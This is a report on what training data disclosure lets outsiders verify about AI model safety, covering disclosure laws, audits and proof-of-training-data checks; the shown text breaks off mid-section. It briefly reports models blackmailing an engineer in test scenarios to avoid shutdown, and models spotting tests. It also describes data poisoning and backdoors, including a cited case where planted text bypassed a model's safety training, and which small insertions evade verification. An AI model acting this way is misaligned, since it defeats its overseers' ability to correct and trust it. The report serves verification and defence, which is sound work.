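# What training data disclosure lets outsiders verify about the safety of AI models

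## The claims, the checkers and the three questions every check must answer

Training data disclosure means telling outsiders what an AI model learned from. The developer, meaning the organisation that trained the model, may publish a description of the data, answer questions about it, hand over part of it, or release all of it. Worries about copyright and privacy have driven much of the demand for disclosure. But developers also make safety claims that depend on training data, such as that nobody planted a hidden trigger in it or that it contained no instructions for making weapons. Such a claim gives outsiders little assurance unless someone other than the developer can check it.

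This report calls whoever checks a claim the verifier. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and outside co-authors pointed out in 2020 that verifiers have different needs. A regulator may want to trace the steps that led to an accident. An academic may want to study a large system without owning the computers to run one, and a rival developer may want to know that its competitors are not cutting corners. Verifiers may get to see anything from a paragraph on a web page to every document.

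A verifier should often test the model first, but tests can miss problems that only the data would reveal. A backdoor is misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so a tester who does not know the trigger will probably miss it. Models have also become more likely to tell a test from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts. A high score also means less if the model met the questions during training. For this reason, *Policy Questions Blog 1* from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, treats test results as much less reliable without information about the datasets.

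### What counts as training data

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict what comes next in a text. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's output fits the data or earns a better score. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Before training, developers collect raw material, remove duplicates and filter out what they do not want, so the result can differ a good deal from what they collected. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on models whose makers published the whole development process, distinguishes a "pool" of 9 trillion cleaned tokens from the "mix" of about 6 trillion prepared for training. A mix may repeat some documents from the pool and omit others, so a verifier who has only the pool has not yet seen the training data.

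Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of documents, called the corpus, and picks up most of its knowledge in the process. For example, *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, describes six open models, four of which learned from the same 22 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. The team also generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of pretraining text by machine. Such synthetic text is training data too, but its qualities depend on the model that wrote it and the instructions that model received. Many developers then add a middle stage on more carefully chosen material, which was about 1.9 trillion tokens for the largest K2-Horizon model.

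Post-training shapes how the model behaves, and its data includes more than documents. Some of it is example conversations, each with a request and a good reply for the model to imitate. Some of it is ratings, which typically mark the better of two replies. Ratings can come from people, but *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, also lists web signals, such as upvotes on Reddit comments, and other AI systems acting as judges. Developers often use the ratings to train a second model that predicts which replies people would prefer, and that model then scores the first model's replies.

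The last kind is the reinforcement learning task. The model attempts something, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, separates training against a learned judge from training against a program, such as a unit test that runs the model's code or a check that the answer matches exactly. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the tasks ran in settings such as a sandboxed computer, a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user. The training data here is the task, the setting, the scoring rule and the model's own attempts. If the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing, no document in the corpus will show it, so a verifier who reads only the task descriptions can miss a great deal.

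Even very open developers differ in how much of their training data they release. Ettinger and colleagues released a dataset for each stage, including the preference pairs and the reinforcement learning prompts. The K2 Team released 21.6 terabytes of pretraining data, but for the later stages they offer programs that others can run to regenerate the data. Generating models usually pick their words partly at random, in which case a rerun would produce a similar but not identical dataset.

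### Four kinds of claim

Test questions are the simplest case. A developer reports a score and claims no contamination, meaning that neither the questions nor their answers were in the training data. In February 2026, OpenAI abandoned a programming benchmark it had published in 2024 and gave growing contamination as one reason (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Contamination matters for safety as well as marketing, because OpenAI had used the same benchmark to track dangerous progress.

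Other claims concern dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two models that anyone can download, states that the company filtered "certain harmful data" about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters out of pretraining. This claim is too vague to check until OpenAI specifies which documents it removed and what test it used to judge them harmful.

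A developer may also claim that nobody poisoned the data by planting documents to make the model misbehave. Such documents may create a backdoor, which a trigger activates. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, also worry about "secret loyalties", where a model works for an attacker's interests across many situations without needing a trigger. They judge that current models lack the abilities for this but may soon gain them. Ordinary backdoors are already feasible. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories. The text ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and let users get round its safety training.

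Unlike the others, the fourth claim explains something that has already gone wrong. A model is misaligned when it acts on aims or dispositions that its developers did not intend and would not accept. For example, in fictional test scenarios, models from several companies blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated the cause of this behaviour in the Claude models of their employer, Anthropic. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded it, either directly or as a side effect of training for other skills. Or safety training might have had a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on habits from pretraining, where science fiction contains many badly behaved AIs. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Part of their evidence is that further training on 14 million tokens of stories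 about well-behaved AIs reduced the bad behaviour. That fits the explanation, though such stories might help whatever the original cause was.

### Three questions

The same three questions apply to all four claims. It helps to keep the questions separate, because a convincing answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to the next.

Every check must establish whether the disclosure is true and complete. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, describe these two properties with terms from statistics. A disclosure has precision if the developer really used the data it lists, and recall if it lists all the data the developer used. A developer that accurately disclosed 95% of its corpus but withheld an embarrassing 5% could pass on precision and fail on recall.

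Even with the right data, the verifier must still establish that it has the claimed property, such as containing no test questions, weapons recipes or poisoned examples.

Does the property of the data tell us anything about the model? The public cares about what the deployed model can and will do, and inferring that from the data requires separate evidence.

Suppose a developer says that its model cannot help burglars open a certain electronic lock because no document in the training data explains how. The verifier receives the entire corpus, establishes that the model was trained on it and that nothing was held back, and searches it thoroughly without finding a document on opening that lock. The verifier then asks the model how to open the lock, and it gives a working method that it has put together from the manufacturer's patent and a general guide to locks of the same type. The disclosure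 was complete and the developer's claim about the data was true, but its conclusion about the model was false.

Real experiments have had similar results. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, filtered weapons-related text out of pretraining data and trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline, so filtering reduced those capabilities without eliminating them.

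Training data can be an even poorer guide to whether a model is misaligned. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a small dataset) on false but otherwise harmless material, such as wrong answers to arithmetic problems. As the arithmetic answers became more wrong, the share of misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. In a second experiment they changed single news facts. An automatic safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any of these false-fact datasets, and an AI judge of harm at most 1.2%, although both caught 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. Models that retained the true fact more strongly after training on the false one were more misaligned. If that is right, the danger depends on how the data relates to what a particular model has already learned, so a verifier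 could not detect it from the data alone.

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether a model can pass on a preference through paraphrases that don't express it. They told a small model to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals, then discarded any paraphrase that changed the original meaning or mentioned the animal. A fresh copy of the same model, trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, named dolphins as its favourite animal 19.1 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model with no such instruction. Training on paraphrases of sentences that insulted dolphins raised the rate by 18.1 points. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, and the preference was harmless, so dangerous traits may not spread the same way. But a verifier who read every one of those paraphrases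 would have found no sign of the preference. Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking which model produced the text, and testing that model, may work where reading the text does not.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

A verifier can show that a corpus contains a test question by finding it once, however little of the corpus they have seen. Showing that the corpus contains no test questions requires access to all of it and a method that recognises a test question in any form, including reworded, translated, or split across two pages. Shen and colleagues make the same point about completeness, noting that an outsider who does not know which pieces of data to test for will find it very difficult to confirm that a developer reported everything.

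Random sampling helps less than one might hope. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of quite different sizes. Suppose that 250 such documents sit in a corpus of a billion. A verifier who reads 100,000 documents drawn at random has a chance of

1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 2.5%

of meeting even one of them. To raise that chance to 95%, the verifier would have to read about 12 million. The same arithmetic limits what a clean sample can prove. If *n* random documents contain nothing bad, the verifier can say with 95% confidence only that bad documents make up less than about 3/*n* of the corpus. For 100,000 clean documents that still leaves room for 30,000 bad ones in the billion, or enough for the attack 120 times over.

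A classifier, a program that sorts documents automatically, can check all one billion of them. But if it wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand, the verifier has about a million false alarms to review. Tuning it to raise fewer false alarms usually makes it miss more real cases. It also finds only the kinds of content that somebody thought to look for.

The claims of no contamination, no dangerous knowledge and no poisoning are all claims of absence. An outsider can refute any of them with a single document but can almost never confirm one outright. A claim to have found the source of a misaligned behaviour usually concerns material that is in the data, so the second question is easier to answer. The third is the difficult one, because the verifier has to show that this material, and not something else, caused the behaviour.

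### Fixing the data in place, and who gets to see it

Three tools from cryptography come up whenever a verifier needs to be sure which data is under discussion.

A hash is a short code that a standard public procedure computes from a file of any size. SHA-256, a widely used procedure, produces 64 characters whether the file contains one sentence or a whole corpus. The same file always gives the same code, changing one comma gives a completely different code, and there is no publicly known practical way to make two different files with the same code.

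A commitment uses a hash to fix the contents of a dataset without revealing them. The developer hashes the dataset together with a secret random number, which prevents outsiders from testing guesses about the contents, and publishes the hash, for example on the day training begins. Later, the developer gives the data and the number to a verifier, who recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one. A match means that the data has not changed since the hash was published, but not that the data was good or that the developer trained on it.

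A digital signature ties a statement to whoever signed it. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Anyone can use the public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't show that the statement is true, but it makes it hard for the signer to deny having signed it.

How much these tools are needed depends on who may look at the data, and there are four main arrangements. Under full publication, the developer releases the data for anyone to download and search, as the makers of Olmo 3 did. In a confidential audit, a chosen verifier inspects non-public material and reports the findings without publishing the material. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) divides these audits into four levels of depth, from a few weeks' work with limited inside information to continuous checking designed to catch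 active deception. With provenance attestation, a person, organisation or device signs a statement of where the data came from or how it was processed, and the verifier relies on the signer. With cryptographic proof, the developer supplies a mathematical proof that hidden data has some stated property, and the verifier checks the proof without seeing the data. A proof that reveals nothing else is called a zero-knowledge proof.

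## Reading what a developer has disclosed

No single disclosure supports every claim, so the verifier first works out what the developer has disclosed and which claims it could help check. Shen and colleagues offer a five-level scale, with two levels of description and three of access. They apply it to goals such as privacy, copyright and contamination, but it also works for the other safety claims.

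### Five levels of disclosure

At the lowest level of disclosure, a developer describes its datasets' sources, sizes and contents, and how it cleaned them. Shen and colleagues treat this as the minimum for any assurance about contamination, because the developer can explain how it removed test questions. It can describe a filter for weapons text in the same way. The reader learns what the developer claims to have done, but still has to take its word for it.

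The next level of disclosure covers the supply chain, including who collected, wrote or labelled the data, and through which vendors and contracts. This is most useful for assessing the risk of poisoning, because it shows which parts of the corpus strangers could have written to, though not whether any of them tampered with it. It would also have helped in the dolphin experiment by showing which model wrote the paraphrases.

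With membership access, the verifier submits a document and learns whether it is in the training data. The verifier can now check for contamination, because they already have the test questions. They can refute a claim that dangerous knowledge was left out by submitting known manuals one at a time and finding one in the data. They can also refute, but not confirm, a developer's account of what caused a bad behaviour, by showing that the suspected material is absent. They mostly can't detect poisoning, because they would need to have the poisoned document already.

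Membership answers also depend on what counts as a match. A search for identical runs of words misses paraphrases and translations. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which models reproduced passages word for word even though such a search would have found no match for them in the training data. The party answering the queries also holds the data, so an outsider cannot confirm a "no" without seeing the data.

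Subset access gives the verifier some of the documents, or the instructions that generated them. If the developer picks the subset, the verifier loses even the weak guarantee that random sampling provides. For reinforcement learning, the program that contains the scoring rule may be more useful to the verifier than samples of the tasks.

Full access lets outsiders check all four claims, in the sense that they can search everything. They still need experiments on models to explain a behaviour, and separate methods to prove that the developer held nothing back.

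### What the law requires

The main disclosure laws only require developers to describe their training data. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who offers the Californian public a generative AI system, free or paid, released since the start of 2022. Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026), in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, point out that this includes companies that substantially modify or fine-tune someone else's model. The law exempts systems whose only purpose is security or flying aircraft, and defence systems offered only to a federal entity. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), an archived copy of the statute, lists twelve items that developers must post on their websites.

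The statute contains no penalty clause. It would probably be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the state seek up to $2,500 per violation, according to Shen and colleagues. Private parties can sue only if the failure to disclose itself cost them money, and they cannot collect penalties. The disclosure requirement also became vaguer after industry objections, when amendments changed "a description" of the datasets in an early version of the bill to "a high-level summary".

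The European Union's AI Act requires a public summary of the training data for every general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including open-source ones. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce it. The office can check whether a developer filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether a particular work was in the data. It can also demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

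| Subject | California's twelve items | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Sources or owners of the datasets | Names and links for large public datasets; the most heavily scraped websites; general descriptions of other sources |
| Purpose | How the datasets serve the system's purpose | Purpose of each web crawler |
| Size | Number of data points, in ranges if preferred | One of three bands for each kind of data |
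| Content | Types of data points | Types of content and languages |
| Rights | Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent; whether the developer bought or licensed it | Whether the developer licensed data; how it respected opt-outs |
| People | Whether there is personal information; whether there is aggregate consumer information | Whether the developer used data from its own users, and from which products |
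| Processing | Whether and why the developer cleaned or modified the data | Measures to remove illegal content |
| Dates | Collection period; date of first use | Latest collection date; period of crawling |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used it | Which models generated it |

Neither list covers test questions or planted documents. California's definition of training includes testing and validating, so a summary that named a benchmark would not show whether the model had learned from it.

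The EU form is more specific but still coarse. Its middle size band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold range. Developers must list the top 10% of scraped domains by volume of content (smaller companies list fewer), so 250 poisoned documents on an obscure website would not show up. The item on illegal content, for which the Commission gives terrorist material as an example, comes closest to a claim about dangerous knowledge. But plenty of chemistry that would help a weapons maker is legal to publish, and the form does not cover data choices that developers make for reasons other than legality.

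California's law may not survive in its present form. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued in late 2025 to block it. The company argues that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, is too vague, and takes its property by forcing it to publish trade secrets. California answers that the required disclosures are factual statements that help people compare products, and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to reveal. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

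xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported. At the hearing Judge Danielle Forrest asked where the state's power to demand information ends. That seems to be the crux. If a few general sentences satisfy the law, xAI's secrets are safe and a verifier learns little. If California insists on enough detail to be useful, the trade-secret argument gets stronger.

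The court's reasoning could matter more for safety than AB 2013 itself. LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that xAI's First Amendment arguments would also call into question California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover large developers' safety practices.

### Three published summaries against the four claims

Large developers were slow to publish training data summaries in Europe. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) and found no summaries using the EU template from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft. Many more were available by the start of enforcement in August, when the AI Accountability Lab counted 39 summaries assessed and 20 still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public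 summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). The lab's researchers still had trouble finding them, and came across those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral largely by accident. Maynard, who compiles a dataset of the summaries, notes that there is no single registry.

OpenAI's California summary lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The category "public data" doesn't help outsiders verify a claim about contamination, because published benchmarks are public data too. OpenAI also says it began collecting data in about 2018, but an end date would be more useful because it could rule out contamination by tests published later. The list shows that the corpus included data from both websites and users, so an attacker could have poisoned it through either, but outsiders can't tell from the list whether this happened.

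OpenAI also says that it takes steps to reduce personal information in its datasets. A similar statement about weapons text would be as hard to check as the company's claim about its gpt-oss models. And someone tracing a bad behaviour can't identify which model generated the synthetic data just from knowing that OpenAI uses it.

Google's California statement has a more basic problem, which is that it covers all of the company's generative AI services together, from advertising and search to YouTube and Gemini. Each of the four safety claims is about a particular model, and a verifier cannot tell which model any line of the statement describes. Google admits that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information, but the same could be said of almost any large corpus. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's California document the most detailed of the three they compared,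 with some information on how the company acquires and processes data, though still not enough to protect privacy or copyright.

Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model follows the EU form loosely, and Blankvoort and colleagues were not sure Microsoft meant it as its official summary. Microsoft answered the form's question about public data by saying that it follows the laws on personal information. The section on scraped data scored zero for transparency. A verifier could not use it to identify websites that strangers can edit, or to compare the collection period with a benchmark's publication date. The document has no section on user data.

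Blankvoort and colleagues scored each document 0, 0.5 or 1 on 242 criteria, with more weight on the important ones. They averaged the results into one grade for transparency and another for usefulness. Phi-4 got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. The summary for Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, did best, with an A and an A+.

These grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, which isn't enough for verification. Bria AI got a B+ and an A for a summary that reports only licensed data, a category for which the EU form requires very little detail. The evaluators worked from the documents, so a well-written false summary could have scored just as highly.

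### Why summaries fall short, and what they are still good for

Shen and colleagues describe three gaps between disclosure laws and what people hope to get from them. One is a specification gap, where the law asks for information that cannot achieve its stated goal. For example, someone who wants to know whether a developer trained on their personal data needs membership access, but the law requires only a general description. The gap is wider for the safety claims, because nobody wrote these laws with them in mind. Shen and colleagues list contamination among the goals that generative AI legislation has yet to adopt.

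Disclosure rules have an enforcement gap when nobody can make developers comply or tell whether what they published is true. Shen and colleagues compare training data disclosure with food labels, a popular model for AI disclosure. In random samples from 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Yet between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Training data is harder to check than vitamin content, and developers have a stronger incentive to be vague, because a precise description may give evidence to people who want to sue them for copyright infringement. A developer may therefore prefer to pay a $2,500 penalty for vagueness.

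Litigation does not always settle the matter either. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports on a copyright case in which Meta had identified just nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material. The judge thought it "rather fanciful" that there were no others. This was a problem of recall, and it arose even though the plaintiffs had a court's help.

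An impact gap exists when a disclosure is accurate and enforced but changes nothing. Readers may not understand it, or every competing product may have the same fault. Developers may also find an easy way to comply. After US law began to require labels for sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting carried little risk of a penalty. Google's use of "may include" looks like the same strategy, because it protects the company whatever the data contains but doesn't tell the reader what is in it.

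Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, objects that even a much more detailed list of a dataset's contents would not explain why they are there or who decided to include them. Web crawlers, for instance, have to choose which pages to visit first, and developers do not publish their rules for choosing. Research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. Documentation written afterwards presents a messy series of decisions as a tidy plan, which makes those decisions hard to contest.

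This objection is strong when the claim depends on a filter. To verify a claim about dangerous knowledge, an outsider needs to know where the developer set the filter's threshold and what data it was willing to lose. The objection is weaker when the claim is that the training data contains no test questions, because finding one there refutes the claim regardless of how it got in.

It is a little unfair to fault training data summaries for failing at safety verification, because their official purpose is mostly to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. The Knight Institute, best known for defending free speech, takes California's side in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) on the ground that a few large companies control nearly all information about how their systems work. Several items on the summary forms are also useful for safety, more or less by accident.

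Collection dates can help outsiders establish that a model was not trained on a benchmark's questions. Suppose a developer gives March 2026 as its latest collection date, and researchers write entirely new questions for a benchmark that June. If the date is right and covers every stage of training, the questions were not in the data. Outsiders can make this check without access to the corpus, but it fails for benchmarks built from older public material, such as past exam papers.

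When a developer names a public dataset, anyone can download and search it, so a single line in a summary can amount to full access to that part of the corpus. The EU form calls for the name of every public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind. It also calls for the names of the models that generated synthetic text, which a verifier would want when looking for traits inherited from those models.

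Disclosure also has some value because it puts the developer on record. If a company publishes a claim that it used no user data, an employee, a leaked document or a lawsuit can prove the claim false, whereas a vague private assurance is hard to contradict. In the EU, a false summary could now also lead to a fine. These risks give developers a reason to be accurate, but also a reason to say as little as they can.

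### Publishing everything

Some developers, including the makers of Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon, publish far more than any law requires. The Apertus developers publish the programs that rebuild their corpus from public sources. Large companies used to publish this kind of detail more often. Hugging Face's 2023 essay *Training Data Transparency in AI* describes how Google went from making the data for its T5 models fully reproducible in 2019 to publishing a single sentence about the data for PaLM 2 in 2023. Since then, fully open models have come mainly from research institutes and public projects.

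The main advantage of full publication for a verifier is that people with other interests can search the data too, including for things the developer never thought of. The best-known example is LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion pairs of image links and captions, parts of which were used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained links to child sexual abuse images. Thiel compared its images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, and used classifiers and similarity searches to look for more. Thiel found more than 3,000 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them.

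A summary would not have revealed these images, because it could have accurately described LAION-5B as image links and captions from the public web. Searching open data also has limits. Fingerprints match only images that somebody has already catalogued, so the count was a minimum.

Thiel could find the images because the dataset was public, but this also gave everyone else a list of where to find them. LAION, the nonprofit that ran the dataset, took it offline and released a cleaned version in 2024. That was plainly right, but it meant that later verifiers had no public access to the version existing models were trained on. Publishing weapons-related text raises a similar conflict.

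Privacy causes a milder form of the problem. The Stack, a public dataset of computer code, requires users to update their copies so that code from programmers who opt out is removed. A verifier who downloads the current version may therefore have a different dataset from the one a model was trained on, in which case its hash will not match a commitment made at the time of training. Developers can reduce the conflict by hosting a search tool instead of the raw files. The search tool for ROOTS, a multilingual corpus, shows relevant snippets with sensitive personal details redacted, and researchers with a specific need can apply for the full corpus.

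Copyright is probably the biggest deterrent to disclosure for commercial developers. Meta disclosed that it had trained its first Llama model on Books3, a collection of pirated books, and this came up in a copyright lawsuit. For Llama 2, Meta cut its description of the training data to a paragraph, plus a page of safety and bias analysis. A developer can reduce the legal risk by publishing links or a program for rebuilding the dataset instead of the data itself, as LAION and Google did. But web pages change and disappear, so the rebuilt dataset will only approximate the original, and many outsiders lack the computing power to rebuild it.

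Trade secret claims are harder for outsiders to assess. xAI told the Ninth Circuit that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. This is plausible because developers compete on data, but outsiders cannot test it without seeing the information xAI wants to keep secret. Disclosures by fully open developers do not settle the question, because few of those developers have a commercial lead to protect.

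The size of a dataset also limits who can check it. Downloading the 21.6 terabytes of K2-Horizon pretraining data would take about 20 days over a 100-megabit connection, and the verifier would still have to search it. In practice, a few well-equipped groups do the searching, and everyone else relies on the tools and findings they publish.

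## Checking that the disclosed data really trained the model

A developer can publish a whole corpus and still mislead people, because the files don't show which model was trained on them. The developer may have trained the model on different data, or on these files plus others.

In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) proposed a public trust that would license data to AI companies. They concluded that, to tell whether a company kept to its licence, the trust would have to check that the company trained on the licensed data, that it trained on no other data, and that the model it deployed was the one the trust had examined. The second check is the hardest because it is hard to show that something is absent.

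The best evidence is a training transcript, which contains the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Developers of large models routinely save checkpoints. With a transcript, a verifier can test whether training on the reported data would have turned each checkpoint into the next.

### From proof of learning to proof of training data

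Researchers first proposed using transcripts to settle who owns a model. Under proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, a person who claims to have trained a model hands over the transcript. Chan and colleagues describe how the verifier then picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and compares the results with the recorded weights. Repeating the whole run would take too much computation, so Jia and colleagues suggested choosing the stretches where the weights changed most. Other researchers later constructed false transcripts that passed this test and took less computation to produce than honest training.

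Safety claims need something stricter. A thief has no reason to fake a transcript if faking costs more than training a new model, but a developer hiding dangerous data might be willing to pay. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, therefore defined a proof of training data, a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier which data produced a given model. Suppose the developer trained on dataset *D\** and obtained weights *W\**. The procedure must satisfy two conditions:

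- If the developer reports *D\**, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
- If the developer reports any other dataset, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − δ₂, whatever false transcript the developer could feasibly compute.

Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half. Choi and colleagues offer tests that make lying difficult, but they do not claim to have met this definition. They concede that any check that requires much less compute than retraining will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few documents.

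One of their tools limits the developer's freedom before training starts. A model's weights begin at random values and its documents arrive in random order, and a computer generates both from a number called the seed. A developer who can choose these freely has room to build a false transcript that leads to the right final weights. Choi and colleagues remove most of the choice by computing the seed from the dataset itself:

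s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, and ∘ means joining the codes end to end. The last item, r, is a 32-bit number that the developer picks, which allows several experiments on the same data.

Changing one comma in one document changes the seed, which determines the starting weights and the position of every document in the run. If a developer deletes an embarrassing document from its report, the reported order no longer matches the checkpoints. The verifier can recompute the seed from the documents' hashes alone, but someone still has to test whether the checkpoints fit the order by examining what the model memorized.

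### Testing checkpoints by what the model remembers

A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never met. Choi and colleagues measure the difference with a memorisation score:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d

Loss measures how badly a model with weights W predicts a text. If the average loss is 3.2 on documents that the developer kept out of training and 3.0 on document d, the score for d is the difference, 0.2.

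Their main experiments used GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, or weights. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens of web text in 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Each step updates the weights once, using one batch of data. For each of the 18 segments of training data, the average memorisation score peaked at the checkpoint saved right after it and then slowly declined. The pattern also appeared in the Pythia models, whose makers published the exact order of their training data, and it was clearer in larger models. It was weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

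The verifier can use this to test the reported order by taking some documents from one segment and counting how many show an above-median rise in memorisation at that segment's checkpoint. If the reported order were unrelated to the real one, about half would. A share well above half across enough documents is strong evidence that the model was trained on those documents when the developer says it was.

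The verifier can run the tests on a sample of the documents. The tests require four sets of loss calculations, each taking about a third as much compute as training on the same text. For a 1% sample, the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3, or about 1.3% of the original training compute.

That figure excludes the most reliable test, retraining a segment. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the reported data and measures the distance between the resulting weights and the next recorded checkpoint, relative to how far the weights moved between the two checkpoints. If this ratio exceeds a set tolerance, something in the transcript is wrong. Retraining one of GPT-2's 18 segments would add about 5.6% of the original compute, so the tests that need less compute are mostly useful for choosing which segments to retrain.

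### What the GPT-2 tests caught and missed

Choi and colleagues simulated four kinds of false transcript.

| What is false | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| The transcript joins two different training runs | A sudden jump in the weights; no memory of data from before the join |
| Some checkpoints are invented | No memorisation peak at those checkpoints |
| The developer skipped some of the reported data | Too many documents with little or no rise in memorisation, even when only 5% were missing |
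| The developer trained on extra, unreported data | Nothing in the memorisation tests; an unusually large change in the weights, which retraining confirms |

Undisclosed extra data matters most for safety, but the tests that need little compute fail on it. The verifier cannot measure how well a model remembers an undisclosed document. In the experiments, adding 50% more web text to one segment, or 5% of computer code, moved the weights noticeably further than usual. A developer could add data to every segment so that none stood out, but then retraining a few random segments would reveal it. Neither test would catch a modest addition to a few segments.

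The smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tried was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens for a segment of about 490 million. If each of the 250 poisoned documents in the experiments mentioned earlier had 1,000 tokens, together they would contain 250,000 tokens, about a hundredth of that amount. Choi and colleagues accept that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors, and it would have similar trouble detecting a benchmark of a few hundred questions. It is much better suited to checking claims about large amounts of data, such as a claim that a developer did not secretly train on a large library of hacking material.

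Small direct edits to the weights also go undetected, and misreported training settings might disguise larger changes. The seed only works if the dataset exists before training begins, but in reinforcement learning the model produces much of its own data during training, so the method does not cover that stage. This limit has become more serious since 2023, because developers now do much to shape their models' behaviour through reinforcement learning. It is also where a verifier might most want to look for the source of a model's misalignment.

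### Replay on different machines

Retraining the same segment rarely reproduces the original result exactly, even when the developer is honest. Computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds them. Different graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) add in different orders, and even one GPU may change its order between runs. The verifier therefore has to tolerate some discrepancy, which gives a dishonest developer some room to cheat.

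*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested a more convenient check than replay, which uses only summary statistics of the run, such as the size and shape of each update. On very small networks of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, the statistics exposed some crude tampering. But none of the detectors tested scored fabricated runs as more suspicious than honest ones when the fabricated runs copied the statistics of genuine training, and only replay caught them.

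They also give the odds. If a fraction *s* of the segments is fabricated and the verifier replays *k* segments at random, the chance of catching at least one is at least

1 − (1 − s)^k

provided that the developer has to commit to the whole run before learning which segments the verifier will pick. With 10% of segments fabricated, 29 replays give a 95% chance. With one segment in a thousand fabricated, the same 29 replays give about 3%.

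Choosing how long each replayed stretch should be is harder. Short stretches require storing an enormous number of checkpoints, while in long ones the rounding differences build up and the tolerance may have to grow. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much this weakens security. They simulated a company outsourcing fine-tuning to a provider it doesn't trust, who manipulates the updates to change the model's answers to 100 chosen inputs. They then let the provider make the largest manipulation that each check would accept.

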